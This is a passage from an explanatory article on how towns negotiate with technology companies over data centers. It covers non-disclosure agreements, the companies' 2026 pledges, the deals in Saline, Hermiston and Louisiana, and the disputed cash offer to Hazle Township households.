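The developer that signs the agreement may be a small company created for one project, and it may sell the site before the payments are due. The agreement therefore needs to bind later owners, and a guarantee from the parent company makes it safer for the town.

### What weakens a town's hand

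Secrecy can keep residents out of the bargaining until most of it is over. Technology companies have often asked local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements and concealed their own involvement with code names and outside developers, so a project may first become public when it appears on a board's voting agenda. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, Ed Negra, a retiree, said that he and his neighbors learned of a planned data center in late 2024 from the sound of chainsaws. The developer was clearing more than 1,200 acres below their homes.

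Secrecy also keeps towns from learning from one another. The Brookings symposium found that local leaders lack good benchmarks for judging whether an offer is fair for the project's size. A technology company has specialist lawyers and engineers and negotiates many such deals, while a rural town may have a part-time attorney and no energy expert. According to Goetzel and colleagues, most officials take the first offer or negotiate only minor changes because they fear losing the project to another place.

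That fear is reasonable when several towns have suitable land and power. Neighboring towns can reduce the problem by agreeing on common terms, as the localities around Fredericksburg, Virginia, did with their tax rate on equipment. Companies also have fewer alternatives than they used to. Goetzel and colleagues argue that the shortage of very large sites with good power connections has given communities "at least a sliver" of leverage.

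State law can take away a town's leverage, for example by limiting what it can exclude through zoning. Local governments also have little say over harm outside their borders, so a deal can satisfy the town that signs it but leave out some of the people harmed. Sugarloaf Township, across the valley from the Hazle site, is fighting a high-voltage line that would probably supply the data center. Its residents would not be eligible for the developer's checks, and one couple there could lose part of their land to a transmission tower through eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use.

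### What the companies offered in 2026

By October, the largest companies were making general offers to communities as well as offers in individual negotiations. The table uses details from *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (Levy and Huamani, 2026).

| Company | Money | Taxes | Non-disclosure agreements with officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $1 billion for host communities in the coming years | No new promise reported | Says it no longer requires them |
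| Google | Local programs to reach $1 billion by the end of 2027 | Full property tax on land and buildings at new campuses | Says it no longer requires them |
| Meta | $1 billion for host communities in the coming years | No new promise reported | Reviewing their use |
| Microsoft | No total reported | Giving up a couple of local tax breaks | Says it no longer requires them |

These sums are small for the companies. The three pledges total about $3 billion over several years, or 0.5% of the more than $600 billion the four companies expect to spend on capital projects in 2026 alone. Texas, Virginia and Georgia together give up at least $3 billion every year by exempting data centers from sales tax.

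Google's promise on property tax also covers only land and buildings, not equipment. In a state that taxes equipment, a town would still have to negotiate the tax on most of the data center's value.

The end of non-disclosure agreements could help towns more than the money, because residents could object or ask for better terms before officials settle them. But Kathryn Hoffman, whose environmental group has sued over two prospective Google data centers in Minnesota, told Levy and Huamani that she sees Google doing more public relations without disclosing any more critical details than before.

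### Three signed agreements

When Trump described the Louisiana checks, his interviewer replied that people in Saline, Michigan, were not getting paid. Saline Township does have an agreement, but the money goes to funds, not households. In 2025 the township board refused to rezone farmland for a data center for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer, Related Digital, sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a type of land use, and the township settled. Related Digital agreed to pay $14 million: $8 million for area fire departments, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for a community fund. That is roughly $6,000 for each of the township's approximately 2,300 residents, or $300 a year over 20 years. The township got the money after refusing, but it might have got more if it had been confident of winning in court.

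Hermiston, Oregon, has spent $13 million of Amazon's fees on its city hall and library. That is about $650 for each of its roughly 20,000 residents, or $43 per resident for each year of the 15-year agreement. The fees have also paid for other things, so the full benefit is larger, but Hermiston gave up property tax in return.

The largest sum comes from a contract that no town negotiated, the utility Entergy Louisiana's 20-year deal with Meta for Hyperion. Entergy says the deal could save other customers $4 billion. Spread over its roughly 1.1 million customers, that would be about $180 a year each. Entergy has kept most of the details secret, and opponents fear that customers will pay for some of the $20 billion in new infrastructure. Gas plants can also run for more than 20 years, so customers need to know who would pay for them if Meta left when the contract ended.

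### Can money settle it?

NorthPoint Development, the company behind the Hazle Township project, is offering a $165 million fund, according to eNCA's *'I call it a bribe'* (2026). The fund would help pay for a new police station, lower trash fees and other benefits. It includes $45 million for the township's 4,500 households, or $10,000 each, which they would receive only once the first building was in service. The whole fund comes to about $37,000 per household, far more per person than Saline Township got.

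Negra calls the offer a bribe. It gives each household a personal reason to drop its objections, though it is not a bribe in the usual legal sense, because NorthPoint is making it openly and to everyone. One in six township residents lives below the poverty line, so the money could be hard to refuse. Jeff Fasnacht, a retired teacher who also opposes the project, acknowledged that $10,000 is a lot for a struggling couple.

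Fasnacht also objects that the check is a "drop in the bucket" next to what his home could lose in value. On a $300,000 house, a fall of just over 3% would cancel it out. Bahar and Wright found that home prices rose in places with data centers, but the average for a whole area can rise even if homes on the nearest streets lose value. A company confident that prices will hold could offer to compensate neighbors whose homes sell for less than an independent valuation. That would protect the people most at risk better than equal checks for everyone.

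Some losses are hard to price. Annie Vinatieri, who is fighting the power line in Sugarloaf Township, said no amount of money could replace the beauty and tranquillity of the place. Companies can compensate people for higher bills, but someone who chose a home for its quiet forest may not want to sell that. Other opponents doubt that companies will keep their word. Sam Burleigh, who helped start a group opposing a potential Amazon-backed project elsewhere in Pennsylvania, called the company's commitments "propaganda". A bond or a penalty would address that doubt much better than another pledge.

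The best argument for Trump's advice to make companies pay, instead of shutting data centers out, is that a town that refuses outright gives up its chance to set terms. The developer may build just outside the town limits, beyond the reach of its taxes and rules on noise and water. Even if the project goes further away, the town may still share the cost of new power plants through its electricity bills.

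But the threat of refusal also gives a town its leverage. NorthPoint was still sending offers to residents of Hazle Township after they had won a court-ordered halt and a municipal moratorium. Balaji Tammabattula, an executive at the data center developer BaRupOn, said of communities that "it's impossible to build without them". A moratorium lets a town hire experts, write noise and water rules and compare offers before it decides. A permanent ban ends the bargaining, which makes sense if residents would refuse any offer. Grove City, Ohio, and Janesville, Wisconsin, chose in November to require a public vote on large projects, so developers there will have to offer terms that most voters accept.
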